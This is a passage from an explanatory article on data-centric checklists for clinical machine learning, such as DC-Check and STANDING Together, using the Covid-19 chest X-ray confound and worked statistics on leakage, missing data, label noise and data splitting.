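# Data-centric checklists for clinical machine learning and the evidence on whether they help

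## What a data-centric checklist is

A data-centric checklist is a list of questions that a team answers about its data while it plans, builds, tests and runs a machine-learning system. In medicine, the system is usually a model that takes a patient's scan, blood results or health record and produces a diagnosis or a risk score. The questions cover where the data came from, which patients are missing from it, who decided what the right answers were, and whether the hospital that will use the model sees similar patients. People who write these checklists argue that many clinical models fail because of their data, and that someone could have found the fault by asking early enough.

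An often-cited case comes from the early months of the Covid-19 pandemic. Research teams building models to detect Covid-19 on chest X-rays had some scans from infected patients, mostly adults, and needed scans from people without the disease for comparison. Many took these from a public collection without noticing that every patient in it was a child. MIT Technology Review's *Hundreds of AI tools have been built to catch covid* (2021) reports that the resulting models learned to identify children rather than Covid-19.

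The patients' ages were public. Hryniewska, Szatkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Checklist for responsible deep learning modeling of medical images*, reproduced the collection's public description, which says the patients were one to five years old and the images came from a women and children's hospital in Guangzhou. But the individual images carried no age, and people copied and merged the collection freely. Arias-Garzón, Tabares-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Biases associated with database structure for COVID-19 detection in X-ray images*, surveyed 46 papers that reported high accuracy and listed 20 of them as taking comparison images from this collection. Some of the 20 also used adult controls, so the count doesn't show how many models were ruined, but it does show how widely an unexamined dataset can spread.

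The checklist by Hryniewska and colleagues includes this question: "Are images of children and of adults labelled as such within the dataset?" When they applied the checklist to public datasets one at a time, the paediatric collection passed, presumably because its description makes the ages clear. What looks like the same collection on another site, with the same 1,349 normal scans, lacked that description and failed. The pass was correct, since there is nothing wrong with a dataset of children, but it didn't help because the problem arises when those scans are combined with adult Covid-19 scans. The team therefore has to check the ages of patients with and without the disease in the data it has assembled.

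Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2022) discuss this case in *DC-Check*, under their first question, on how a team selected or collected its data. Their prompts cover provenance (where the data came from) and pertinence (whether it suits the task), and either would have led a careful team to check the ages. They call such failures "entirely avoidable", a judgment that was easier to make because the fault was already well known when they wrote the question. They also concede that the checking is still largely manual.

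Sometimes, too, the question can't be answered. A study described in *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?*, from Cincinnati Children's, found no age information for a third of the images used to train medical AI tools. Of the 512,608 images with age information, 6,026 came from children.

### How a clinical model is built and judged

A developer starts with examples, each with a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give. The label may be a laboratory result or one doctor's opinion, and the choice affects what the model learns. Derek Driggs, a Cambridge researcher, and his team reviewed 415 Covid-19 imaging tools and found none fit for clinical use. He told MIT Technology Review that many scans were labelled with a radiologist's opinion. A model trained on them learns the radiologist's biases as well as the signs of disease. He would have preferred labels based on PCR test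 results.

The developer then splits the examples into training, validation and test sets. The developer fits the model on the training set, chooses between versions of it on the validation set, and uses the test set only at the end, to estimate how the model will do on new patients. That estimate is valid only if the test patients are new to the model. If scans of one patient are in both the training and the test set, the model can score well by recognising the patient. This is one form of data leakage, in which the model receives information during development that it would not have in real use.

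Several numbers describe the result, and they can point in different directions. Suppose 1,000 patients come through a clinic and 50 of them have the disease. The model flags 45 of the 50, so its *sensitivity*, the share of sick patients it catches, is 90%. It clears 855 of the 950 healthy patients, so its *specificity*, the share of healthy patients it correctly leaves alone, is also 90%. That sounds good until someone counts the alarms. There are 45 true ones and 95 false ones, and the *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged patients who are actually sick, is

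$$\frac{45}{45+95}\approx 32\%.$$

If the same model is used on a ward where half the patients have the disease, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the figure rises to 90%.

Most models produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it triggers an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more sick patients but also raises more false alarms. The *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because the AUC doesn't depend on a particular threshold or on how common the disease is, a model with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms.

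Plain accuracy, the share of all patients classified correctly, is worse. *Generalizability of Machine Learning Models* (Maleki, Ovens and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a head and neck cancer dataset in which few tumours had spread to distant parts of the body. A model that predicts "no spread" for every patient is 94% accurate on this dataset but misses every case of spread.

None of these measures helps if the test set has the same fault as the training set. In the Covid-19 work, the test controls were also children, so a model that had learned to detect age rather than disease could still score highly. Maleki and colleagues deliberately reproduced this fault with the ages reversed. They trained a model to distinguish pneumonia scans from the paediatric collection from normal scans of adults. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, was 98.7%. When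 tested on scans of healthy children, it classified only 3.86% correctly and labelled the rest as pneumonia.

Researchers can guard against this in two ways. They can use external validation, which means testing the model on patients from a place or period not used to build it, and they can check performance separately in subgroups, by age, sex, hospital or device. A Covid-19 team that had tested its model only on infected and uninfected adults would have seen its score fall sharply.

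### DC-Check and the data-centric idea

Seedat and colleagues call the usual way of working *model-centric*. The dataset stays fixed, often because it is a public benchmark, and the developer tries to improve the architecture or the algorithm. The van der Schaar Lab, which developed DC-Check, adds on its website that developers then tend to regard data as somewhat external to machine learning. *Data-centric* work gives systematically improving the data priority over refining the model, a task some people regard as solved in certain settings.

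The DC-Check paper treats this split as too crude for a whole project and defines data-centric AI more broadly, as methods and tools to "systematically characterize, evaluate, and monitor" the data that a team trains and tests on. What the team learns about the data should then shape its choices about the model. For instance, if the labels turn out to be noisy, the team might pick a training method that tolerates wrong labels. This position is milder than the slogan suggests, because the team still works on the model.

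The Covid-19 tools are a fair argument for focusing on the data. Laure Wynants, an epidemiologist at Maastricht University, and her team assessed 232 prediction and diagnosis algorithms and judged none fit for clinical use. She complained to MIT Technology Review that the models "almost all use the same techniques with minor tweaks" and make the same mistakes. Changing a model's architecture doesn't remove a shortcut in the data, and a better model may find the shortcut sooner.

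Nabeel Seedat and Mihaela van der Schaar of the University of Cambridge and Fergus Imrie of UCLA released DC-Check in November 2022. An IEEE journal later published the work as "Navigating Data-Centric Artificial Intelligence With DC-Check". They wrote the checklist for practitioners (machine-learning engineers, data scientists and software engineers) and for researchers, who also get a list of open problems under each question. They don't list clinicians as intended users, and the checklist is not specific to medicine. Its two worked examples are a system for detecting diabetic eye disease and one for predicting which buildings in Pittsburgh will catch fire.

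Its thirteen questions fall into four stages:

- **Data:** how the team selects, cleans and assesses what the model will learn from.
- **Training:** how knowledge of the data, such as noisy labels or a mismatch with the intended patients, affects the way the team trains the model.
- **Testing:** how the team splits the data, and whether it looks beyond average performance.
- **Deployment:** how the team watches for data shift, a difference between the data behind the model and the data it meets in use, and what it does then.

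The aim is to get teams thinking about these things before they build. The van der Schaar Lab's *DC-Check* page also presents the answers as useful to regulators and organisational decision-makers. This use is only a hope, and the checklist doesn't require teams to show their answers to anyone.

### Four kinds of document

People use the word "checklist" for at least four different things, and evidence about one of them says little about the others.

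DC-Check is a *process checklist*, and the Covid-19 list by Hryniewska and colleagues is intended as one. The people building the model fill in a process checklist, ideally before they start and again as they work. By answering "yes", they claim to have done the check, or at least to have thought about it, and usually only their colleagues can know whether they did. Of the four kinds, it is the only one meant for use when a team downloads its comparison scans.

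Researchers use a *reporting guideline* much later, when they write up a study. TRIPOD+AI covers prediction models and CLAIM covers medical imaging. Here a "yes" means that the paper reports the item, often with a page number, not that the work was done well. A Covid-19 paper that gave its controls' ages as one to five would satisfy an item on participants' ages even though its model was useless, but an alert reader could then see why. Maleki and colleagues similarly complain that the guidelines available in 2022, including the original TRIPOD and CLAIM, offered little or no guidance on sound method.

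*Documentation templates* are used to describe a dataset or model for its later users. The makers of a dataset write a datasheet, and the developers of a model write a model card covering its training data, performance and limitations. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. They worded their questions to discourage yes/no answers and state that they did not intend them as a checklist. Makers who write a datasheet commit to describing the dataset frankly, but Gebru and colleagues are clear that the datasheet does not prove what the dataset contains.

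Seedat and colleagues distinguish DC-Check from datasheets and model cards partly by timing, saying that those document things after the fact. This is not quite fair to datasheets, because Gebru and colleagues want dataset makers to read all the questions before collecting any data, and to change their plans if the questions reveal a problem. The firmer difference is who answers the questions. The makers of the paediatric collection had already disclosed the ages, and a formal datasheet would have repeated them. The mistake happened later, among people who used the data without reading about it or who got a copy without the description. The child-and-adult mixture that Maleki and colleagues built now has a card, RSNA's *Batch x-ray*, with a plain warning that the diagnosis is confounded with the source of the data, but the warning only helps people who read it.

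Reviewers use *appraisal tools* to judge other people's finished work. With PROBAST+AI, the current version of a tool for assessing prediction models, a reviewer answers a series of questions about possible bias, and a "yes" means the reviewer judges that the study handled the point properly. *The need to separate the wheat from the chaff in medical informatics* (Cabitza and Campagner, 2021) presents the IJMEDI checklist, written for the *International Journal of Medical Informatics*. This checklist is only partly an appraisal tool, because both authors and reviewers fill it in. Authors tick "not applicable", "no" or "yes" for each of its 30 items, and reviewers then tick "OK", "minor revision" or "major revision". A major revision on a high-priority item is a good reason to reject the paper.

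Even that might not have revealed that the data included children. One IJMEDI item requires the average age of the subjects and the spread of ages, but authors could meet it by reporting both for the whole dataset. The odd spread might have made a reviewer suspicious, but separate figures for the infected and the uninfected would have made the problem clear.

### The rules for a pilot's checklist

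The prestige of checklists comes largely from aviation, and pilots' checklists follow rules. Fell, Mohammadi and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility of deep learning in digital pathology whole slide image analysis*, set out four that they took from Dan Boorman, an engineer at Boeing:

- There is a fixed pause point, a clear moment to stop and consult the list.
- The list has five to nine items that nobody must miss, and takes less than 60 seconds.
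- Each item is a short reminder to an expert and does not replace expertise.
- People use the list regularly in the field, and its authors revise it in the light of that use.

These rules suit situations in which a trained person under pressure knows every step but may forget one. Surgical checklists address much the same problem. Machine-learning checklists fit the rules poorly, even when their writers have the rules in mind. Fell and colleagues say they followed Boorman's guidelines for their checklist on reporting pathology models, but the summary of their assessments has 14 rows. The checklist by Hryniewska and colleagues has 22 items, several of which require a radiologist to go through the images.

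DC-Check departs further, with thirteen questions, most containing several prompts, spread over a project that may last months. It sets no point at which work must stop until the team has answered, and an answer can take a paragraph or a page. The paper describes the questions as "by no means prescriptive, complete, or exhaustive" and expects teams to find some more relevant than others. DC-Check does follow the third rule by leaving the judgement to its users, and the lab planned to keep the website's tools and methods up to date. The paper gives two worked examples but reports no field test with working teams.

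The deeper difference is that a pilot finishes an item such as setting the flaps only when they are set, while a team can answer a DC-Check question candidly and completely without fixing the problem. In the Pittsburgh fire example, the data quality entry records that nobody explicitly assessed it, because the data came from government sources with their own checks and balances. A Covid-19 team could have given a similar answer about a well-known collection of scans from a hospital in Guangzhou.

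## What the checklists ask about data and training

DC-Check's first eight questions, four on data and four on training, cover the steps from first choosing data to having a trained model. An appendix lists example tools. The questions are short and general, so the team has to supply most of the clinical content.

### Selecting and cleaning the data

Question 1 asks how the team selected, collected or curated its dataset. Its prompts include provenance and pertinence, which bear on the children's scans in the Covid-19 models, and whether the team collected the data only once. Hospitals change their scanners and treatments, so a dataset collected once gradually stops resembling current patients. Seedat and colleagues also warn about feedback loops, in which a system's output changes the behaviour that later becomes training data. Their example is a recommendation system, but a clinical model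 could create a feedback loop too. Suppose a model warns that a patient is deteriorating, and the patient recovers because doctors treat them early. The record then contains alarming signs followed by a good outcome, and a model retrained on many such records could learn that the signs are harmless.

A good answer lists each data source with its dates and places, and explains how patients entered the dataset and who is missing. If the sick and healthy patients came from different places, it compares them. The appendix provides no software for these tasks.

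Question 2 covers cleaning and pre-processing. The UK's National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database shows what there can be to clean. Hospitals filled in its clinical records on spreadsheets during the pandemic, and the NHS published code to tidy them. Breger, Selby and colleagues (2023), in *A pipeline to further enhance quality, integrity and reusability*, went through the records of 6,931 patients with a positive test and found many faults that the code had missed or made worse:

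- One hospital had entered the code for a past heart attack for all 1,872 of its patients. Once the researchers discarded its entries, the share of patients with a history of cardiovascular disease fell from 58% to 23%.
- Hospitals coded sex in incompatible ways, such as 1/2 and 0/1. Correcting this raised the number of patients recorded as female by 78%.
- Three hospitals wrote dates with the day first where the database expected the month first. The NHS code produced 1,664 wrong dates from them, since 4 March and 3 April are both perfectly good dates.
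- One column for oxygen levels held partial pressures from four hospitals, saturations from 17 and a mixture from one more.

A model given the uncorrected heart-attack column would learn something about which hospital a patient had attended and rather little about the patient's heart.

DC-Check lists tools for cleaning data, including schema validation, in which software compares every value with a permitted type and range. This would catch some of the faults, such as the decimals that Breger and colleagues found some hospitals had entered instead of percentages for the oxygen a patient is breathing in. Ordinary air contains 21% oxygen, so any lower figure is impossible. But schema validation would miss an erroneous entry of a past heart attack or of 3 April, because both are permitted values. To find those errors, someone has to compare hospitals and know what is medically plausible. A good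 answer to question 2 therefore gives each cleaning rule and the number of records it changed, so that a clinician can object.

### Missing values

DC-Check covers missing data under question 2, with a prompt about whether there is any. Hospital records nearly always have missing data, so the useful part of the answer is the reason it is missing.

Statisticians distinguish three cases. Let $R$ be 1 if a test result is in the record and 0 if it is missing, let $x_{\text{obs}}$ be everything the record does contain about the patient, and let $x_{\text{mis}}$ be the result that the test gave or would have given. The result is *missing completely at random* if

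$$P(R=1\mid x_{\text{obs}},x_{\text{mis}})=P(R=1),$$

and *missing at random* if

$$P(R=1\mid x_{\text{obs}},x_{\text{mis}})=P(R=1\mid x_{\text{obs}}).$$

If neither equation holds, the result is *missing not at random*, meaning that even among patients whose records look the same, the chance of a missing result depends on what the result would have been.

Procalcitonin is a blood marker that rises in serious bacterial infection. *From Medical Records to AI-Ready Datasets* (Anghel, Anghel and colleagues, 2026) mentions a cohort in which doctors measured it only in the most severe patients. If the gaps came from a laboratory machine that broke down on arbitrary days, the values would be missing completely at random. If doctors order the test based on temperature and blood pressure, and the dataset holds both, the values are missing at random. Tested and untested patients with the same temperature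 and blood pressure then have similar procalcitonin on average, so a team can estimate the missing values from the recorded ones. The estimate is still an extrapolation for patients with a normal temperature if none of them are ever tested. If doctors also order the test for patients who look ill in ways nobody records, untested patients have lower levels on average than tested patients with the same temperature and blood pressure, and the team can't tell from the dataset how much lower.

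The crudest method on DC-Check's list is to fill each gap with the average of the recorded values. Suppose doctors test 200 of 1,000 patients and find an average of 5 units, while the other 800 would have averaged 0.2. Filling the gaps with 5 makes the overall average 5 instead of 1.16, and gives 800 fairly well patients the blood result of a seriously infected one. A better method on the list, MICE, predicts each incomplete column from the other columns in turn. It does this several times with some random variation, so that the results reflect the uncertainty about the filled-in values. In its usual form, MICE assumes that the data are missing at random. Researchers can't confirm this from the dataset, because they would need the missing values to check it.

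A missing value can also be informative. An order for procalcitonin shows that a doctor was worried, and a model can use that. As Anghel and colleagues put it, the model may learn patterns of testing rather than of disease. Such a model would perform well until the hospital started testing everyone on admission.

The Covid-19 database shows that a team can lose information by treating all missing values alike. For history of high blood pressure, some entries said "unknown" and others were blank, and the NHS code turned both into blanks. Breger and colleagues compared the two groups of patients and kept the categories separate. Of the patients with a blank, 37% had chronic kidney disease and 3% needed intubation, compared with 10% and 10% of those marked "unknown".

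A good answer about missing data gives the share of missing values for each variable, broken down by hospital and patient group, with the reasons where known. Anghel and colleagues propose recording the reason as a code, such as "not clinically indicated", "refused", "lost to follow-up" or "extraction error". They warn against using zero for a missing value and, more seriously, against counting an unknown outcome as a good one, for example by recording "no readmission" when nobody knows whether the patient returned to hospital within 30 days.

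### Assessing quality and adding synthetic data

Question 3 is whether the team has assessed the quality of its data, with prompts on completeness, diversity, label quality and which examples are easy or hard to learn. Several of the suggested tools track how strongly a model favours each example's recorded label during training. The model favours the label early and consistently for easy examples, its predictions fluctuate for ambiguous ones, and it never favours the label for hard ones.

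A chest X-ray may be hard for a model to classify because its label is wrong, because the image is blurred, or because the patient has a real but unusual form of the disease. The numerical difficulty score doesn't distinguish these causes, so a clinician has to look at the image. Seedat and colleagues suggest filtering out the difficult examples or testing the model rigorously on them. In medicine, filtering seems riskier because it may remove the unusual patients a doctor would want help with. They also acknowledge that most scoring methods depend on the model, so two models of similar accuracy can flag different patients as hard. A convincing answer to the checklist would report how many labels a second clinician checked, how often the two clinicians agreed, and what the team did about disagreements.

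Question 4 asks about synthetic data, and teams can answer no to it more often than to any other question. Synthetic data are new, artificial patients produced by a generative model. DC-Check distinguishes them from augmentation, which makes altered versions of existing examples, such as a slightly rotated scan. Teams usually use synthetic data for privacy, when a hospital can't release real records. DC-Check also suggests using them to add patients from underrepresented groups and to build fairer datasets. For example, a team with only 30 patients who had a rare complication may be tempted to generate 3,000. The paper lists generators for privacy, underrepresented groups and fairness.

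Anghel and colleagues are wary of adding synthetic patients to balance a training set because generated patients, like repeated copies of real ones, add no independent clinical information. They also cite simulation work in which corrections for class imbalance harmed calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual risk. Suppose 2% of patients have a complication and the team adds synthetic cases until half the training set has it. The odds of the complication in the training set go from 2:98 to 1:1, a factor of 49, and the model's predicted odds rise by about the same factor. A patient whose real risk is 2% gets a prediction of 50%, and one whose real risk is 10% gets 84%. The ranking of patients, and therefore the AUC, may not change, but a doctor who took the percentages at face value would overtreat nearly everybody. A team that uses synthetic data should therefore explain why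 it needs them and how it generated them, and should check the predicted risks on real patients in their real proportions.

### Choosing a model and matching it to its use

Question 5 asks whether the team has searched over model architectures and hyperparameters, the settings that a developer chooses before training, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree. The dataset should limit this search, so the question concerns data even though it resembles the model-centric habit that DC-Check was written against. Anghel and colleagues warn that 50 variables collected on 120 patients carry a high risk of overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in the training set, and that 1,000 patients may be too few if only 20 of them have the outcome. On data like these, a complicated model that narrowly beats the rest may have done so only because it had more chances to score well by luck.

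The Pittsburgh fire project team gave a reasonable answer. For commercial buildings, it compared logistic regression, a simple and old method, with three more flexible methods and chose one of the three. The team recorded which settings it had searched systematically and which it had tuned by hand. DC-Check also prompts teams to consider building domain knowledge into the model. For example, a clinical team might prevent the predicted risk of kidney failure from falling as creatinine rises.

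Question 6 asks whether the training data match the anticipated use. The typical fault is using a model built at a teaching hospital, with new scanners and very sick patients, at a district clinic that has neither. A good answer compares the patients, equipment and moment of prediction in the training data with those in the intended use. If they differ, DC-Check recommends more suitable data first. Where that isn't possible, it suggests transfer learning, in which a developer continues training an existing model on a smaller dataset from the new setting, or domain adaptation. In one version of domain adaptation, a network learns features that help predict the disease but help a second network as little as possible to identify which hospital an image came from. Both methods usually need data from the new setting, which Seedat and colleagues say is a problem in low-resource healthcare. If the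 clinic's patients really are healthier, domain adaptation may also erase a difference the model needs by forcing the two sets of images to look alike.

The fire team expected no mismatch, because the city stayed the same and the model always used the latest data. A hospital could give the same answer about its own wards, but that answer would be less safe to rely on. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents the STANDING Together recommendations on diversity in health data. It lists changes that can happen within one place, such as a new blood test, a new treatment, or a switch from paper to electronic records.

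### Training for the worst-off group

Question 7 is whether the data contain subsets or groups of interest. The concern is that a model can do well on average but badly for some patients, partly because training usually optimises average performance.

A *loss* $\ell$ measures how wrong the model's prediction is for one patient. Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise the average loss over all $n$ patients, where patient $i$ has data $x_i$ and label $y_i$:

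$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big).$$

If the patients fall into groups, with $n_g$ patients and an average loss of $L_g(\theta)$ in group $g$, the same quantity is

$$\sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{n}\,L_g(\theta).$$

A group that makes up 2% of the patients therefore has 2% of the influence. The alternative is to minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta),\qquad L_g(\theta)=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big).$$

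In a hypothetical dataset of 900 adults and 100 children, model A has an average loss of 0.10 on adults and 0.60 on children, while model B has 0.18 on adults and 0.25 on children. A's overall loss is $0.9\times0.10+0.1\times0.60=0.15$ and B's is 0.187, so ordinary training favors A. Judged by the loss on the worst-off group, B is better, with 0.25 against A's 0.60, but it is somewhat worse for adults.

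Group-DRO, the method that Seedat and colleagues list for this, keeps a weight for each group and raises the weight of groups with high loss during training. It requires each patient's group, which medical records often don't contain. A large neural network can also fit every training example almost perfectly, including those from children. The worst-group loss on the training set is then near zero, and the method changes little unless the developer also limits how closely the network fits the data. If one group has a high loss because its labels are unreliable, the method will give the most weight to the least reliable labels. Getting more patients from that group, or better labels for them, would be preferable where a hospital can do so.

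Somebody should decide openly whether to accept lower overall accuracy, and there is no consensus that training methods are the right way to make that choice. Alderman and colleagues decline to endorse or recommend fairness methods because the validity of these methods is still under study. They ask teams that use one to document the reasons, the method and the results. A team that answers question 7 well therefore names the groups, gives their sizes, and explains why it trained for average or group performance. The fire team answered most of this in two lines, saying that there were different property types and that it had optimised for the average.

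### Noisy labels

Question 8 is whether the features or labels are noisy. A little label noise does more damage than one might expect when the disease is uncommon.

Take 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease, and flip 5% of the labels at random. Of the 100 sick patients, 95 keep a positive label and 5 get a negative one. Of the 900 healthy patients, 45 get a positive label. The dataset now shows 140 positives, or 14%, and the share of them who really have the disease is

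$$\frac{0.10\times0.95}{0.10\times0.95+0.90\times0.05}=\frac{0.095}{0.14}\approx 68\%.$$

So an error rate of 5% makes nearly a third of the positive labels wrong, but only 5 of the 860 negative labels belong to sick patients.

The same noise distorts test results. A perfect model would flag exactly the 100 sick patients, but scored against the noisy labels, it would seem to catch only 95 of 140 positives, a sensitivity of 68%. A team might then spend months trying to improve it. Predicted risks are also distorted. If a patient's true risk is $p$, the chance of a positive label is $0.95p+0.05(1-p)=0.05+0.9p$, so a model that learned the noisy labels faithfully would predict a risk of about 6% for a patient whose true risk is 1%.

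DC-Check lists three types of tools for training on data with wrong labels. Robust loss functions limit the penalty when a prediction differs from its label, so that a few wrong labels can't distort the model too much. Extra network layers can estimate how often each true label is recorded as a wrong one. Sample selection trains mainly on examples whose labels seem likely to be correct. In co-teaching, for example, two networks train side by side, and each selects low-loss examples for the other to learn from.

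These methods work best when errors are scattered, but clinical errors often aren't. Radiologists miss faint tumours more often than obvious ones, and sometimes the label measures the wrong thing for every patient. Alderman and colleagues describe an algorithm for allocating healthcare resources whose developers used past costs as a stand-in for medical need. Health systems had spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm systematically underestimated how ill they were. A robust loss function wouldn't help there, because the problem would remain even if every cost figure were accurate. The remedy was to reformulate the algorithm.

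A good answer to question 8 therefore first describes how the labels were produced and where errors are likely to concentrate, and then names a training method. The fire team had again checked nothing, reasoning that its data came from official sources, but the data on the 1,872 heart attacks also came from an official source.

### What two clinical instruments add

DC-Check's questions are general and leave out some that people who work with patient data would ask. Two clinical instruments cover different parts of what is missing. The STANDING Together recommendations concern bias and who is represented in a dataset. The guide by Anghel and colleagues, published in August 2026, is for doctors who want to turn routine records into a dataset fit for modelling.

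| | DC-Check, questions 1–8 | STANDING Together | 2026 AI-readiness guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Engineers, data scientists, researchers | Makers of datasets and, separately, their users | Clinicians, with the technical team reviewing |
| Missing data | Is there any? | How much, why, and does it differ between groups? | Does each gap have a coded reason? |
| Labels | Are they noisy? | Who chose them, and do they stand in for something else? | What are the outcome's criteria, source and timing? |
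| Groups | Are there any of interest? | Who is absent, and whom might the tool harm? | Are the rules for including patients written down? |
| Result | Written answers | Written documentation | A score out of 20 and nine grounds for stopping |

STANDING Together has 29 recommendations, 18 for people who document datasets and 11 for people who use them. It recommends that dataset makers name any groups that a reader would expect to find but that are missing, and explain why they are missing. For example, people with impaired mobility may be less able to attend a trial's screening appointment. Dataset makers should also report how many patients have "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say" recorded under an attribute such as ethnicity, and whether patients described themselves or staff did it for them.

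Other recommendations concern measurement. Pulse oximeters, the clips that read blood oxygen through a fingertip, overestimate it in people with darker skin. A cleaning routine that converts all oxygen readings to one unit, as Breger and colleagues' does, does not correct this error. DC-Check's question about noisy features could in principle lead a team to find it, but STANDING Together asks directly about differences in measurement between groups. STANDING Together also covers topics that DC-Check's data questions omit: what patients were told about the use of their data, whether they consented, which laws and permissions applied, and whether communities such as Indigenous peoples have a say over data about themselves.

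The recommendations' authority rests on consultation. *Data Fit for Health Equity*, a later account, describes four rounds of voting involving over 350 people from 58 countries. Alderman and colleagues originally reported that over 350 people gave input of some kind, but that 194 people from 25 countries voted in the first survey round and 71 in the third. The survey rounds were also a weak filter, since an item was dropped only if at least 75% of voters wanted to exclude it, and none was. A final meeting of 26 people removed three items and added one. This process is decent evidence that informed people consider the questions worth asking, but not that asking them improves a model. Alderman and colleagues say that the recommendations should prompt inquiry "rather than acting as a checklist".

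The 2026 guide is a checklist with ten domains: the clinical task, the cohort, the core variables, the outcome, the timing of measurements, missing values, standardisation, files such as images, the data dictionary (a document that defines every variable) and readiness for validation. The clinical team marks each domain incomplete, partially complete or complete, for 0, 1 or 2 points. A total of 0 to 7 means the dataset isn't ready, 8 to 12 means it is fit only for exploration, 13 to 16 means it is usable with important limitations, and 17 to 20 means model development can begin after further review.

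Two of its demands have no real counterpart in DC-Check's data questions. The team must say what one row of the dataset represents, since 500 X-rays may come from only 100 patients, and it must specify when every measurement was taken. In an invented example, a team has records of 420 orthopaedic patients and wants to predict complications before surgery. The "CRP" column, which records a blood marker of inflammation, holds values from before the operation for some patients and from after it for others. Using the later values would be data leakage.

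That dataset scores 14 out of 20, which would normally put it in the "usable with important limitations" band. But mixed timing is one of nine blocking criteria, which delay modelling whatever the score. Others include an undefined outcome and a missing data dictionary. DC-Check has no blocking criteria. After the team separates the CRP values by date, documents the missing results and completes the dictionary, the score rises to 19.

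The scores deserve less weight than the blocking rules. Anghel and colleagues say that they chose the bands by judgement, that they used equal weights because they lacked evidence for any others, and that nobody has yet validated the instrument. Nobody knows whether two doctors would give the same dataset the same score. None of the ten domains covers whether groups are fairly represented, which is where STANDING Together is strongest. A dataset containing only men could score 20 if its inclusion rules specified men.

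### Models whose training data the team cannot see

All these questions assume that someone on the team can examine the training data. A hospital that buys a finished model, or sends its notes to a general-purpose language model, usually can't. It doesn't know which sources the developer used, what was removed in cleaning, how the labels were checked, how much of the data was synthetic, or which kinds of patients were scarce. It can compare the available models, but it can't see how the developers arrived at them. It can answer only half of question 6, because it knows its own patients but not the patients in the training data.

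*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) extends the TRIPOD+AI guideline to language models in medicine. Every study should describe the sources of its training, tuning and evaluation data, though "unknown" is an acceptable entry. Each study should also give the dates of the oldest and newest text in each dataset, the model's name and version, and the last date of training. Studies that evaluate a closed model should add the date they ran it. A team using someone else's model must cite whatever the developer has published on these points or state that the information isn't available.

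"Not available" is easy to confuse with "not applicable". *AI-Assisted Hypothesis Generation for Hospital Quality Improvement* (2026) describes a system that prompts general-purpose models to work through hospital records. Its completed TRIPOD-LLM checklist marks the items on developing and fine-tuning a model as not applicable, because the researchers changed no parameters. This is correct, since the guideline reserves those items for other kinds of study. The items on data sources, however, apply to all studies. The developer's data shaped the model's answers whether or not the hospital helped choose that data.

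A pressing question for generative models is whether the test data were also in the training data. Miao, Chen and colleagues (2024) present a checklist for studies of such models, MI-CLAIM-GEN, in *The Minimum Information about CLinical Artificial Intelligence Checklist*. They tell researchers to assume that a generative model's training data include almost any public dataset. Researchers should not test on such a dataset unless they can show that the model never trained on the task or that the data appeared after its training ended. The last training date, an item in TRIPOD-LLM, helps establish the second condition. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, a review of work in radiology, raises the same doubt about whether test data are independent.

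Researchers can also ask the model to reproduce large parts of the dataset. A model that can do this has memorised them, but a failure to do it proves little, because a model may have memorised data that it doesn't reproduce on request. Miao and colleagues want this possibility listed as a limitation of any test on public data.

The checklists treat the prompt as something a team tunes, like a hyperparameter. A team that tries 40 wordings and reports the best has fitted the prompt to the patients it tested them on. MI-CLAIM-GEN therefore calls for a separate set of examples for choosing the prompt, and mentions earlier studies that used 5% of the data or at least 50 to 100 samples. No patient should appear in more than one set, and the team should publish every prompt it tried, with its results. A hospital can report all of this because the data are its own, but researchers don't always do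 so. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to studies of kidney medicine and found that many gave incomplete information about their data and left out details of their prompts.

For the remaining questions, a hospital has to test the model itself. It can't count on the vendor of a chest X-ray model to say how old the healthy patients in the training set were, but it can run the model on X-rays of healthy adults and healthy children from its own archive and count the false alarms in each group. The result holds only for the version tested, and Miao and colleagues note that developers of closed models may change them without warning.

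## What the checklists ask about testing and use

Two of DC-Check's last five questions are about testing an existing model, and the other three are about running it. Seedat and colleagues contrast the car industry's crash tests and wind tunnels with the usual test of a machine-learning model, an average score on held-out data.

### Splitting the data

Question 9 covers how the team split its dataset, including whether it used a public benchmark and whether it split at random. A random split measures how well the model does on more examples from the same patients, hospitals and years, but a hospital usually wants to know how well the model will do on its own future patients.

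Suppose every patient has five X-rays, and a team assigns each image at random, 80% to training and 20% to testing. A test image comes from a patient absent from the training set only if that patient's other four images also landed in the test set, which has a probability of $0.2^4$, or 0.16%. Almost every test image therefore has at least one image of the same patient in the training set, which the model can use to recognise the patient. Splitting by patient prevents this by keeping all five images in the same set.

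Splitting training and test data by hospital matters when other hospitals will use the model. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, cite pneumonia models that did not carry over from one hospital's X-rays to another's because the hospitals produced their images in subtly different ways. Transfer in one direction also doesn't guarantee transfer in the other. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, built models to predict deaths on the general medical wards of seven Toronto hospitals. Models from academic hospitals transferred to community hospitals, but not the reverse.

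Splitting by date matters because a hospital uses a model on future patients. Under a random split, a model may be trained on patients from 2024 and tested on patients from 2022, so it benefits from information about treatments and coding habits that nobody could have had in 2022. The Pittsburgh fire team did this well, training on six years of data, choosing variables on the seventh year and testing on the eighth.

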